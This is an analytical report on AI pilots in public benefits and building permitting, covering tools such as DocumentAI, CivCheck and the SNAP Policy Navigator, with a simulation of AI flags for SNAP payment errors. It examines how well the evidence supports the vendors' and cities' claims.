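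- A sequence of prompts had the model summarize the policy, turn the summary into an outline of the logic, and then write the code. The final program did not run.

Each stage added errors, although the team had expected the sequence to reduce them. The summary wrongly required people aged 51 to 59 to register and left out exemptions for people who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline then exempted every caregiver, although the policy exempted only those caring for a young child or an incapacitated person. A program built on both mistakes could have wrongly required some applicants to register and wrongly excused others.

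These scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, especially in writing code. The evaluation was also limited because the two people who scored the answers in the first two experiments were not experts in the states' policies, and the team had no standard set of test cases for the code.

The problems with the source documents are more likely to persist. Georgia split its SNAP manual across many PDFs, and California's Medicaid plan included scanned pages, some with revoked policy crossed out in pen. Software that extracts only the printed text would miss the pen marks and treat the revoked policy as current. A stronger model may read the scans better, but it can't retrieve a passage that the agency never put in the database.

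Stanford's RegLab and Colorado's labor department ran a randomized controlled trial of an AI adjudication tool with real adjudicators and historical cases, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*. Unlike scores for sample answers, this more realistic kind of test can measure whether staff decide cases better with the tool.

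### Nava's document and form-filling tools

Nava, a public benefit corporation that builds software for government services, has worked on using AI to check applicants' documents since at least 2024. Its *Experimenting with AI-powered tools in public benefits* describes a GPT-4o prototype that identified documents and judged whether they met SNAP requirements. Nava called the prototype reliable at identifying documents, though the account gives no error rates. Applicants and the staff who help them apply reviewed it positively.

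Nava's current tool, DocumentAI, only checks whether an uploaded document is legible and of the right type, then extracts key fields for staff to review. It contains no eligibility policy. *Six Weeks to Launch*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Civic Tech Chat, reports that Nava built the first version in six weeks for Pennsylvania, after the 2025 federal law known as H.R. 1 put pressure on states to reduce payment errors.

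Applicants can decline to use DocumentAI, and they can submit a document even if the tool flags it. These options preserve a SNAP household's right to file an incomplete application. They also protect people with unusual documents that the software may not recognize, such as the handwritten invoices common in informal work.

DocumentAI gives confidence scores for its results, but its developers warn that these scores do not measure accuracy. In the pay-stub example, a tool could give a high score to its reading of $690 even though it had chosen take-home pay instead of gross pay. An agency that sent only low-confidence fields to staff would miss that error.

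Maryland is now testing the tool on documents that people submit to show they meet SNAP's work requirements. In September, Nava (2026) announced that it had just started a pilot with 10% of users of OneApp, the state's online application, and aimed to expand it statewide by December. If the state chose those users at random, it could compare them with the other 90% to see whether caseworkers had to request fewer documents a second time and whether fewer eligible people lost benefits. Nava says the tool can "drastically improve data accuracy", but it needs results from such a comparison to support that claim.

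Maryland's SNAP payment error rate has fallen, but DocumentAI does not explain the drop. Conduit Street's *Maryland Significantly Reduces SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) reported it in July, two months before Nava announced the DocumentAI pilot. By then the state had hired nearly 200 caseworkers and supervisors since early 2023, increased training and redesigned its forms.

Nava's form-filling assistant is used earlier, while a caseworker helps a family apply. It searches the organization's databases and benefit systems for the client's details and enters them in the application. About a dozen staff at a Riverside County, California, agency were using it in March, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). The tool marks each field it has filled and explains where the data came from. The caseworker then corrects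 and approves the form.

In response to staff feedback, the assistant now scans the form for missing information before it starts, so the caseworker can ask for items such as a medical record while the client is still there. It also hides its running commentary by default because staff found it distracting during conversations. That may be sensible with a client in the room, but the reasons for each entry must remain easy to open, because the assistant could copy last year's wage from an old database record into several applications at once.

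Riverside caseworkers have since finished a pilot in which they used the assistant with real families. Nava (2026) scheduled a presentation of the results for August 27, but the announcement gave no figures for accuracy or time saved. An agency considering the tool should ask how many fields staff had to correct and how many mistakes they found only after submission.

### Code for America's policy navigator

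The SNAP Policy Navigator answers caseworkers' questions about the rules. Code for America is building it with the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model powers it. It draws on federal regulations, selections from state manuals and official policy directives, according to Government Executive (2026). In the pay-stub case, a caseworker might ask whether to convert a fortnightly wage when the job ended halfway through the month. The answer would depend on whether the caseworker knew the job had ended and said so in the question.

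In May, Code for America (2026) announced that every response from the navigator would be "grounded in verified federal, state, and county policies". Relying on official sources should reduce errors, but answers may still be incomplete. In the second Georgetown experiment, GPT-4o had official manuals and still left out much of what the evaluators were looking for. The navigator may do much better because it uses Claude, a different and newer model. Testing it would require real policy questions with answers from state experts, and a check that each cited passage supports the answer and is still in force.

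Nava's experience with a similar tool is a reason for caution. Its early chatbot, which drew on a database of state policies and program rules, had "highly variable" accuracy in 2024. Nava then had the model summarize the passages it retrieved, so staff could check the source. Chen, Esposito and colleagues later evaluated a Nava chatbot and found it could improve accuracy, particularly for newer staff.

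Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* calls the navigator the partnership's first pilot and promises a full suite of tools. The May announcement also lists reviewing eligibility documents and drafting plain-language messages to recipients as future tasks. A model that answers policy questions well may still review documents inaccurately, because document review also requires reading the right figure from the right page.

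## Pre-checking building permit applications

The City of Seattle tested CivCheck from March to October 2025 on plans for small homes, such as townhouses and backyard cottages, and published the results in June 2026. The company's employees loaded real applications into the software, and city staff compared its findings with their own. The trial can show how often CivCheck found the faults that staff found. But no applicant used the tool, so Seattle's reported time savings are estimates of what would happen if applicants fixed those faults before submitting.

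### What CivCheck found at intake

The intake test used 29 applications that had recently passed intake screening, so the city had a record of why staff had sent them back. CivCheck ran the original versions through 34 completeness checks. Some were for a document, such as a drainage plan or a rat abatement form, and others were for details within a document, such as a signature, a drawing's scale or a north arrow.

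Staff had logged 90 reasons for rejecting these applications. CivCheck found 48 of them and missed 7 that its 34 checks covered. The other 35 concerned requirements outside those checks.

Seattle's headline figure of 87% means that CivCheck found 48 of the 55 reasons its checks covered. It found 53% of all 90 reasons. The 87% figure helps the city judge whether the checks it set up work, but the 53% figure matters more to applicants, because staff can send an application back for any of the 90 reasons. Even if CivCheck had made no mistakes, it would have found only 55 of the 90, or 61%.

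The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, a public summary of the trial, calls the completeness checks "87% accurate". "Accurate" is a loose term here, because the figure counts only faults that staff found and excludes everything CivCheck correctly passed. The sample of 55 reasons is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 94%. The range would be wider if the misses were concentrated in a few applications.

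### Four waived surveys

CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey, which maps a site's slopes and levels. The city typically requires a survey in such cases, but the intake screener had used discretion to waive it. One site had steep slopes, which normally trigger the requirement, but all the work was inside an existing basement. The screener consulted the city's geotechnical team, which confirmed that the work was unrelated to the slopes outside.

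CivCheck's four flags matched the usual rule but were wrong for these projects, which made up about one in seven of the 29 applications. If Seattle had required a result with no flags before submission, those applicants would have had to order a survey or find someone at the city to override the tool.

The city could add an exception for work inside an existing basement, but that wouldn't cover, say, a deck at the flat end of a sloping lot. An exception broad enough to cover both could let through a project that needed a survey. The screener solved the problem by asking a specialist about the one site, which a fixed check can't do.

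Seattle suggests further tuning, and perhaps letting applications proceed if they pass most of the checks. A general pass mark would be crude, because a missing survey on a dangerous slope would count the same as a missing north arrow. It would be better to let applicants proceed with a specific flag unresolved if they give a reason. Staff could then judge whether the reason is good enough.

Staff discretion can favor experienced applicants. An architect who handles dozens of projects a year will know when to ask for a waiver, while a first-time applicant may not know that waivers exist. Seattle hopes CivCheck will make the process fairer by giving everyone the same information about what to submit. For that to work, the tool would also have to tell people when they can ask for a waiver.

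### Silence and agreement in plan review

For plan review, CivCheck ran up to 67 checks on matters such as building height, smoke alarms and stair width. The test covered 57 applications that staff were reviewing at the time, and CivCheck performed 1,262 checks in total, or about 22 per application. Reviewers finished their normal review before looking at CivCheck's results, so the tool could not influence their initial judgement.

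Reviewers gave feedback on 86 of these checks. The City of Seattle took the lack of feedback on the other 1,176 as "implying agreement". Some reviewers probably did agree, but others may have skipped the result, run out of time, or decided that a small disagreement wasn't worth reporting. Several reviewers found the software clunky and complained that it opened irrelevant documents by default, which probably discouraged them from going through every item.

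The city also compared CivCheck's results with the reviewers' final decisions. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on reviewers bothering to object. The two matched in 91.7% of cases. In 6.4%, CivCheck passed an item that the reviewer required the applicant to correct, and in 1.9%, it flagged an item that the reviewer approved.

If those rates apply to all 1,262 checks, about 105 results conflicted with the reviewers' own decisions. Reviewers gave feedback on only 86 checks, so they must have given none on at least 19 of the conflicting results.

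An agreement rate of 91.7% does not show what share of the necessary corrections CivCheck caught. Most items on most plans are fine, so a tool can agree with reviewers very often by passing nearly everything. CivCheck missed necessary corrections on 6.4% of all items. If reviewers required corrections on 10% of items, CivCheck caught only 36% of those corrections, and a tool that passed every item would have agreed with reviewers 90% of the time. If reviewers required corrections on 30% of items, which is also consistent with the published rates, CivCheck caught 79% of them.

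Missed errors outnumbered false flags by more than three to one. An applicant who mistook a pass for approval could be disappointed, and the city recommends explaining to applicants what a pass means.

These rates also combine results from different versions of the tool, because CivCheck adjusted its checks during the trial to match reviewers' interpretations. The city reports that accuracy improved, but measuring the final version's accuracy would require testing it on new applications.

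### Why coverage matters as much as accuracy

As the City of Seattle explains in its summary, pre-screening a permit application removes a review cycle only if it flags every correction that staff would have required. If a tool helps an architect fix nine faults and staff then find a tenth, the plans still go back and the architect waits about another month.

The 29 applications in the intake test had about three rejection reasons each. Suppose an application has exactly three faults, and the tool's chance of catching one doesn't depend on whether it catches the others.

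| Tool | Chance of catching each fault | Chance of catching all three |
|---|---|---|
| CivCheck as tested | 53% | 15% |
| The same 34 checks, with no mistakes | 61% | 23% |
| Every intake check, with CivCheck's 87% success rate | 87% | 66% |

Perfecting the existing checks would help a little, but extending them to everything staff look for would help far more, even if the tool kept making mistakes at the same rate. The percentages are only illustrative because real faults are not independent.

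Seattle estimated the effect on waiting times by applying two scenarios to past projects. For intake, Scenario A assumes that applicants fix every fault CivCheck caught in the trial. Scenario B assumes that the tool covers every intake check and that applicants fix every completeness fault before submitting.

| | Actual | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, median days | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
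| Intake, average cycles | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Plan review, median days | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Plan review, median cycles | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

In recommending a further pilot, the city cites a possible 46-day reduction at intake. That number comes from Scenario B, which describes a tool nobody has yet built for Seattle. The version in the trial would save 25.5 days if applicants acted on every correct flag.

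The plan-review estimates are weaker. Many of the 57 applications were still under review, so the city used the history of similar projects that had received permits in the previous 12 months. Scenario A assumes CivCheck eliminates one zoning review and one ordinance and structural review. Scenario B assumes it eliminates one review by every team, and therefore a whole review cycle. The trial did not show that CivCheck could do either.

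Removing two reviews in Scenario A saves only 15 days, while removing the whole cycle in Scenario B saves 44, because an average of six teams check the plans in parallel and a cycle lasts as long as the slowest team takes. If the zoning team finishes in two weeks instead of three but the drainage team takes four, the applicant still waits four weeks.

Before Honolulu opened CivCheck to the public, it had already cut its average code review for residential plans to nine days, from a peak of six months or more. Yet the median residential applicant who received a permit in 2024 had waited around 288 days, according to News From The States.

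Seattle expects CivCheck to cover completeness better than compliance. The city's building codes contain thousands of requirements, some too complex to automate easily, while completeness checks involve a smaller set of documents and drawing standards. Reviewers had similar expectations. Of the 13 who answered a survey, 11 thought CivCheck would help applicants submit more complete plans, but only 7 thought it would reduce the number of review cycles.

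Compliance checks could still prevent some common mistakes. Of the applications that the City of Seattle sampled, 75% had a problem with maximum lot coverage, which limits how much of the lot buildings can occupy, and 44% had a problem with smoke alarms. An architect can add a smoke alarm to a drawing in minutes, but a house that covers too much of its lot may need a new design. The architect would therefore benefit from a warning about lot coverage much earlier than the day before submission.

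Even the completeness rules were sometimes too vague to program. While setting up CivCheck, the city had difficulty defining which projects needed which documents. Clearer rules would help applicants whether or not they used the tool, and one reviewer thought that more use of checklists could improve applications "with or without the use of AI". A city that clarifies its rules and introduces a pre-check at the same time should be careful about crediting the software with all the improvement.

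### Toronto lets applicants answer a flag

Seattle interviewed 20 people from outside the city government, mostly architects, developers and designers, about using CivCheck. They saw a demonstration in which the AI was not running, so they could comment on the idea but not on the tool's accuracy. Most liked the idea. Some objected that checking that the AI had found the right drawing would be a new task for them, and one architect worried about whether there would be "access to a person that can help us override in unique cases".

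Toronto's pilot, which also uses CivCheck, lets applicants respond to the tool's findings. The one-year pilot began on August 27 and covers projects on residential buildings with no more than two units (City of Toronto, 2026). The tool labels each item "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant". Under the city's instructions, applicants can respond to a "needs attention" label by showing where the information appears in the plans, uploading a corrected file, or explaining why the requirement doesn't apply. For example, someone renovating a basement on a steep lot could explain that the work won't touch the slope.

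The tool is voluntary, and staff review every application in full whether or not the applicant used it. A false flag may waste an applicant's time, but it can't stop them from applying. Applicants who complete the pre-check submit its report with their plans. If that report includes their explanations for disputing flags, the city could count how often staff accept them. If applicants regularly dispute a check and staff agree with them, the check probably needs rewriting.

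Toronto plans to assess the quality of applications and the effect of the pre-check on review times, but it has not yet published results. It will have to account for who chose to take part, because applicants who volunteer for an extra check may be more careful than others, and their plans might have passed review faster than other applicants' plans even without it.

### Austin's narrower tool

Austin launched an optional pre-check in September 2025 for people using its expedited residential service. The tool, made by the company Archistar, covers zoning rules such as height limits and setbacks for new buildings with one to three homes. The City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool* describes it as "AI-powered" but adds that it is a rules-based engine with no generative AI. Its performance is therefore weak evidence of how well a generative model would read plans.

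Austin says preliminary testing shows that the tool cuts staff time on zoning review in half. The city doesn't say how many applications it tested, how long reviews took before, or how it made the comparison. Even if the claim is correct, applicants may not get their permits much sooner, because they still have to wait for the other teams. The city mentions only the "potential" to eliminate a zoning review cycle.

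Clariti's *AI Plan Review Software Buyer's Guide for Permitting Departments* places Archistar in a group of tools with "minimal to no impact on permit review timelines". Clariti owns CivCheck and competes with Archistar, so its opinion deserves as much caution as Austin's claim.

In Kingston, Ontario, city staff rather than applicants were to run Archistar's software from August 31, 2026, according to the City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes*. Staff would run it after receiving an application and then send the applicant a report. Applicants don't have to operate the tool, but they learn about a missing document only after they apply. Kingston expects shorter processing times and fewer revisions, and will need to measure both.

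### Honolulu's claims and the city's records

The largest claims for CivCheck come from Honolulu, which opened it to the public in December 2025. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology* gives these averages for the first quarter of 2026:

| | With CivCheck | Without CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Days to a permit decision | 32.5 | 73 |
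| Review cycles | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Corrections | 7.7 | 23.5 |

The figures come from a performance report by Clariti and compare just 19 permits with 17 others. Applicants could choose whether to use CivCheck, so the 19 may have involved better architects or simpler projects. A few small alterations in one group and a few new houses in the other could account for much of the difference.

The drop from 73 days to 32.5 is 55%, but other published figures are higher. The department won its award for a project said to cut review times by 70%, and Clariti advertises 80% faster approvals in Honolulu. The department also told Civil Beat, a local news outlet, that an earlier trial had reduced prescreening delays by 71%, but Civil Beat could not verify this.

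The way Honolulu measures time also favors CivCheck. Civil Beat reported that the city starts counting only after an application leaves the tool, and the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting recommends starting in CivCheck a few weeks before submission. If an applicant spent three weeks there making corrections that would otherwise have been made during the official review, the true saving would be 19.5 days rather than the 40.5 the department claims. That would still be worthwhile for someone waiting to build.

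Permits have been moving faster overall, according to city records. In Civil Beat's analysis, the median wait for a new building permit was 2.5 months between August 2025 and April 2026, down from four months in the same period a year earlier. CivCheck can explain very little of this drop. Honolulu had introduced a new permit management system, HNL Build, in August, four months before CivCheck's public launch, and more than 17,000 permits were in process under the new system by mid-April. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* reports that just over 50 applications had used CivCheck.

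Part of the improvement may not be real, because in many cases the city has stopped counting the time spent on prescreening. The median wait for commercial permits, which were not eligible for CivCheck, rose from 85 days to about four months. The department said these projects were more complex and that it had trouble filling vacancies for engineers and electricians.

The backlog had grown by September, according to *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (Caires, 2026), a Hawaiʻi Public Radio report. Applications had risen by 34% since HNL Build began, so the backlog might have grown even if the new tools were working well.

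It will be harder to judge CivCheck from Honolulu's later figures because the city's Priority Review program moved applications checked with the tool straight to prescreening and plan review. These applicants could get permits sooner by moving ahead in the queue, even if CivCheck had found nothing wrong with their plans. Other applicants may have waited longer as a result.

Then, on September 1, 2026, Honolulu made CivCheck mandatory for most new homes, additions and alterations. The city rejects eligible applications that have not gone through it, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*. The requirement removes the comparison group of similar projects that don't use the tool. It also makes false flags more serious, because applicants need an ID from CivCheck before they can submit. The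 department recommends that a design professional handle the process, which could add an expense for homeowners who draw their own plans. Nearly all the people Seattle interviewed thought making such a tool optional would ease their concerns.

### Titusville

Titusville, Florida, uses SwiftGov, a tool that reads plans after the city receives an application and cites a rule for each problem it finds. The available figures come from the tool's maker, Swiftbuild.ai, rather than the city. Construction Links reported the company's claim that some zoning reviews in Titusville took less than an hour. Those could have been the easiest cases, and the claim doesn't include how long such reviews took before or how long applicants waited for their permits.

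Swiftbuild.ai also reports that its reviews of single-family homes are at least 90% accurate, according to the Florida League of Cities' *Buyers Guide AI Tools for Building Permitting* (2026). As Seattle's results show, a tool can score well on accuracy and still miss a large share of corrections. Contracts reportedly range from about $50,000 to nearly $2 million, and the company told Axios that it had signed more than $3 million worth in Florida (*How Florida cities are using AI to streamline building permits*, 2026). A city considering SwiftGov could ask Titusville for its permit dates and for the corrections that staff made after the tool's review.

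### Planning applications in England and New South Wales

Planning permission in England is separate from approval under the building rules. The local council decides whether a project is an acceptable use of the land, considering things like its effect on neighbors. The planning process begins with validation, which is much like Seattle's intake screening.

Milton Keynes City Council tried an AI tool called Valon for validation and other planning work from October to December 2025. According to the Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon*, the time from receipt to validation fell from 15.8 days to 7.6, and the time from validation to decision from 53.1 days to 43.2. These figures come from the public planning register, not officers' impressions. But the council had no comparison group and the pilot lasted only three months, so the faster times may have had other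 causes, such as fewer applications arriving before Christmas.

The council also estimated that Valon could free about 1,360 officer hours a year, assuming an 80% time saving on validation, the top of the 60–80% range that officers reported. At 60%, the saving would be 1,020 hours. The published results do not show how often Valon overlooked a missing document or asked for an unnecessary one, so validation may have become faster but less accurate.

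Conventional software can save time too. *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025), by MHCLG Digital, the UK housing ministry's digital team, reports on councils that tested two digital planning products, PlanX and the Back Office Planning System. The councils saved 40% of the time they had spent validating and assessing householder applications, or 35 minutes per application in the London borough of Lambeth. A council considering an AI tool should therefore compare it with a better online form and case system, as well as with its current process.

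In 2024 New South Wales opened a grant program that awarded more than A$2.7 million to 14 projects, representing 16 councils, to test AI tools mainly for use before applicants submit. Four councils launched a tool publicly, while the rest ran internal trials, according to the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence in NSW planning*. The state calls the tools "proven" but gives no figures for accuracy or time saved alongside its list of grants. The councils that kept their trials internal may have the most useful evidence, since they could say whether the tools made too many mistakes, covered too few rules, or needed more work before the public could use them.

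## Flagging errors in benefit cases before payment

When a building department misses a fault at intake, the applicant bears most of the burden. In SNAP, a state that makes too many payment errors will soon have to cover part of its benefit costs. Several states have therefore bought or built AI tools to find errors before benefits go out. The most detailed estimate of what these tools could achieve comes from a simulation, and the states' own figures are much less detailed.

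### The cost-sharing rule

Historically, the federal government paid for all SNAP benefits and split the cost of administering the program with the states. The budget law of July 2025, known as H.R. 1 or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, raised the states' share of administrative costs to 75%, starting in October 2026. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must also pay part of the benefits. The table applies the cost-sharing scale in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) to a hypothetical state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year.

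| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

Because the scale has steps, a small cut in the rate can save a lot of money while a larger one saves nothing. This state would save $50 million a year by cutting its rate from 6.1% to 5.9%, but nothing by cutting it from 9.8% to 8.2%. The rate is also estimated from a sample of cases, so a state near a threshold could land on either side by chance. As of October, USDA had not issued rules on how it would apply the scale, according to the Congressional Research Service.

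The national rate for fiscal year 2025, 10.62%, falls in the top band. Only nine states were below 6%, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Farm Bill proposal fails in U.S. Senate ag committee* (2026). Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, cites a Brookings Institution count of 35 states that could have to contribute. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, estimates the cost at $15 million to $1.9 billion a year, depending on the state, according to Can We Still Govern?'s *The Looming SNAP Crisis No One Is Talking About*.

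The other six states and the District of Columbia had such high error rates in 2025 that the law gives them extra time. A state at 13.33% or more that year starts paying in October 2028, and one at that level in fiscal 2026 starts in October 2029. So a state with a rate of 13.2% could owe 15% of its benefit costs while a less accurate state owed nothing. *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this exception may tempt officials to keep their rates high, and cites reporting from New Mexico and a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland. Cato wants Congress to repeal the exception and keep the deadline.

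For the first bill, which covers fiscal 2028, a state can use the lower of its 2025 and 2026 rates. Each later bill depends on the rate from three years earlier. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026, so a tool that starts work in early 2027 can't reduce the first two bills. It would first affect the bill for fiscal 2030, which begins in October 2029.

### The delay in Congress

Congress had not postponed the rule by early December 2026, but negotiations were continuing. On August 6, the Senate Agriculture Committee voted down a farm bill that would have delayed cost sharing by a year. Democrats, who wanted a two-year delay, defeated it by one vote with two Republicans absent, Iowa Public Radio reported. The committee approved its bill with the one-year delay on September 16, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026). The bill the House passed in April contains no delay.

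The Senate committee's version would also raise the top share from 15% to 20%, starting in fiscal 2031. Amy Klobuchar, the committee's senior Democrat, is still asking for at least two years. The Cato Institute reports that the Republican chairman of the House Agriculture Committee is open to that.

Cato argues that a delay would weaken states' incentive to improve. But the Senate bill would let states base their first payment, in fiscal 2029, on the lower of their 2026 and 2027 error rates. A tool that worked well in early 2027 could then reduce a state's first payment, which it can't do under current law.

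### What a score tells a reviewer, and what a flag does

Suppose a household of five has two wage earners and a high rent. A risk model estimates a 40% chance that the case contains an error, and a supervisor sends it to an experienced reviewer before payment. The reviewer doesn't know whether to check the wages, the rent or the list of household members, and the case may be correct. With an AI flag, the reviewer would instead see that the lease shows rent of $950 while the case record shows $590, and may be able to resolve the discrepancy just by opening the lease.

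The score can also help reviewers find errors that the file doesn't show, because the model learns from past cases in which quality control reviewers interviewed the household again and found things that were not in the file. Households with several changing sources of income may get high scores partly because they have often had income the agency didn't know about. A reviewer who sees the score could ask about other jobs, even though no document mentions one.

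Even simple rules for choosing which cases to review may help. Chohlas-Wood cites a case study from the Safety Net Response Network, a group that helps states share ways to reduce errors, in which one state projected that three such rules would cut its payment error rate by about 25%. The state based this forecast on historical data and estimates of which errors reviewers could correct. Even if the forecast proved right, a state starting at a 10% error rate would end at 7.5% and still have to pay 5% of its benefit costs.

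### Errors that leave no trace

An AI tool that reads the case file can only find errors that the file reveals. Federal quality control records give a cause for most errors, and Chohlas-Wood used these causes to decide which errors a tool could plausibly detect.

| Cause | Example | Assumed detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | The caseworker enters rent of $590 from a lease that shows $950 | Yes |
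| Reported information not applied | The household reports child care costs, but the caseworker leaves out the deduction | Yes |
| Policy applied incorrectly | The caseworker counts income that the state's policy excludes | Yes |
| Required verification missing | The file has no proof of wages | Yes |
| Information not reported | The applicant never mentions a second job | No |
| Inaccurate information from an outside contact | An employer gives the wrong number of hours | No |

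The line between detectable and undetectable errors is rough. He also counted as detectable the errors that arose from incomplete or incorrect information the agency had no duty to verify, though he acknowledges that some of these may leave no visible discrepancy. For example, if an applicant understates her rent and the agency accepts her word, the form and the case record will agree.

A reviewer may also be unable to correct an error that a tool detects. If a tool notices that a file has no proof of wages, the caseworker can't find the correct wage in the file and would have to ask the household, which gets at least 10 days to reply. Chohlas-Wood warns that flags that are wrong or hard to resolve could slow approvals and lead to burdensome requests for documents, but his simulation doesn't measure either effect.

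### How the simulation works

Chohlas-Wood took errors that quality control reviewers had already found and simulated which ones a tool would flag. No AI model read any case files for the study. The results show what a tool with a given level of accuracy could do for a state, but not whether any existing tool is that accurate.

He used USDA's public records for fiscal 2024, covering the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. Each record describes a household and its benefits and lists any errors by cause and by the part of the case where they occurred. He grouped those parts into twelve categories, such as earned income, shelter and utilities, and medical expenses.

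For the risk scores, he adapted a public model from the Better Government Lab and trained it on records from 2022 and 2023. The model uses household size, income, deductions, shelter costs, benefit amount and the time since the agency last approved the household. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. In the median state that needed to improve, the model would give a case with an error a higher score than a case without one about 77% of the time.

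He then compared three ways of using reviewers' time:

- With risk scores alone, reviewers start with the riskiest case and check a fixed set of categories, such as earned and unearned income.
- With AI flags alone, reviewers check the flags in whichever category has cost the state the most in past errors, then move to the next.
- With both, reviewers check all the flags, riskiest cases first, and then search the cases that have no flags. They don't search a flagged case for other errors.

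The main assumptions favor flags in both speed and success.

| | Checking an AI flag | Searching one category without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 80% | 50% |

He also assumed that the tool would flag 80% of detectable errors and that 80% of its flags would be correct.

### A batch of 200 errors

Suppose 1,000 cases contain 200 detectable errors. The tool flags 160 of them and raises another 40 false flags. Reviewers spend 5 minutes on each of the 200 flags, or about 17 hours in total, and correct 128 errors. Of the 72 that remain, the tool missed 40 and reviewers failed to correct 32 that it had flagged.

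Chohlas-Wood puts a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, including employee benefits. At that rate, the review would cost about $667, or roughly $5 per corrected error, and the federal government would reimburse a quarter of the cost. But if the cases also contained 100 errors that left no trace, the reviewers would have corrected only 43% of all errors.

At this pace, a reviewer corrects 7.7 errors an hour. Without flags, a reviewer can search six categories an hour and corrects an error half the time when there is one. That would be three corrections an hour if every category contained an error, and 0.6 if one in five did. Much of the advantage of flags therefore comes from the assumptions about time and success. The simulation adds an estimate of how much each state would benefit.

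### How many states got below 6%

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. Combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. In the 25 jurisdictions where both the combined method and risk scores alone got below the threshold, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median, and the combined method was cheaper in 22.

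California and Massachusetts show why fewer states get below the 6% threshold with AI flags alone. In California, checking flags quickly brought the error rate below 6%, while reviewers using risk scores needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, the rate was still above 6% after reviewers had checked every flag, so they had to search for errors the tool had not flagged to get below it.

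To reach the target, the District of Columbia would have had to eliminate about 57% of its payment errors, measured in dollars, but the combined method eliminated 55%. This was partly because reviewers who had dealt with a flag did not look for other errors in the same case. When Chohlas-Wood let them search the other categories in flagged cases as well, and followed the risk ranking throughout, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though at a higher cost in most of them.

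The simulation's low starting error rates make success easier than it would be in practice. USDA's public records leave out households that quality control found ineligible, whose entire benefit counts as an error in the official rate. The rates in the simulation were generally a few percentage points below the official ones, so a state that reached 5.9% there could still owe money.

For each level of spending, Chohlas-Wood also chose the set of categories that turned out to work best, but a real agency would have to choose in advance. Choosing afterwards helps both methods that involve searching without flags, so it is unlikely to explain the combined method's advantage.

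### When the assumptions change

The next table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 27, that got below 6% under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk scores alone | AI flags alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 25 | 19 | 26 |
| AI can detect only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported and inaccurate information | 25 | 27 | 27 |
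| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all detectable errors | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 25 | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| Searches without flags succeed 80% or 90% of the time | 27 | 19 | 27 |

The kinds of errors the tool can detect matter more than how reliably it detects them. By itself, a tool that flagged every detectable error would bring only two more jurisdictions below the threshold. A tool that could also find unreported income would bring eight more below it, but it would need information from outside the case file, such as wage records from employers.

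Reviewers matter as much as the tool. If they correct only 60% of the real errors they see, the combined method reaches fewer jurisdictions than risk scores alone. The later search may still find an error that the tool missed in an unflagged case, but under the combined method nobody rechecks an error that a reviewer wrongly dismissed.

The combined method still cost less under every change that Chohlas-Wood tried, though the size of the advantage varied a lot. Using risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined method when searches without flags succeeded 80% of the time, and 4.2 times as much when each flag took 10 minutes to check. Even when reviewers knew which cases contained errors, searching those cases cost 3 times as much as the combined method, because the reviewers still had to find the errors.

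### Where the estimate is weakest

The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to search one category. The ratio fell to 3.5 at 5 minutes and rose to 14 at 20 minutes. In the case study that Chohlas-Wood used as a rough benchmark, experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes per case. For the same two categories, he assumed 20 minutes in his main estimate and 10 minutes in his fastest scenario. Faster reviewers may catch fewer errors, but a state with a quick and effective manual review would probably save much less than the sevenfold figure implies.

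He also kept the share of correct flags fixed at 80%, which requires a very low rate of false alarms. In the batch of 1,000 cases, a tool checking twelve categories per case would make 12,000 checks, and only 40 of them, or one in 300, could produce a false flag. In Seattle's plan-review test, 1.9% of CivCheck's checks produced a false flag. A SNAP tool with that rate would raise 228 false flags and 160 correct ones in the same batch, so most of its flags would be wrong. Reviewers would need about 32 hours instead of 17, but they would still correct about four errors an hour, so the tool might remain worth using.

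In the simulation, the only harm from false flags is the time spent dismissing them. If reviewers in a real office accepted a tenth of the 40 false flags in the original batch, four households with correct benefits would end up with incorrect ones.

A real tool's mistakes would also be less evenly spread than simulated ones. Chohlas-Wood omitted flags at random, so every detectable error had the same chance of being missed. A tool that read handwritten invoices poorly would repeatedly miss errors for house cleaners and day laborers, while performing well for people with printed pay stubs. A state could reach 80% overall with a tool that was nearly useless for some groups.

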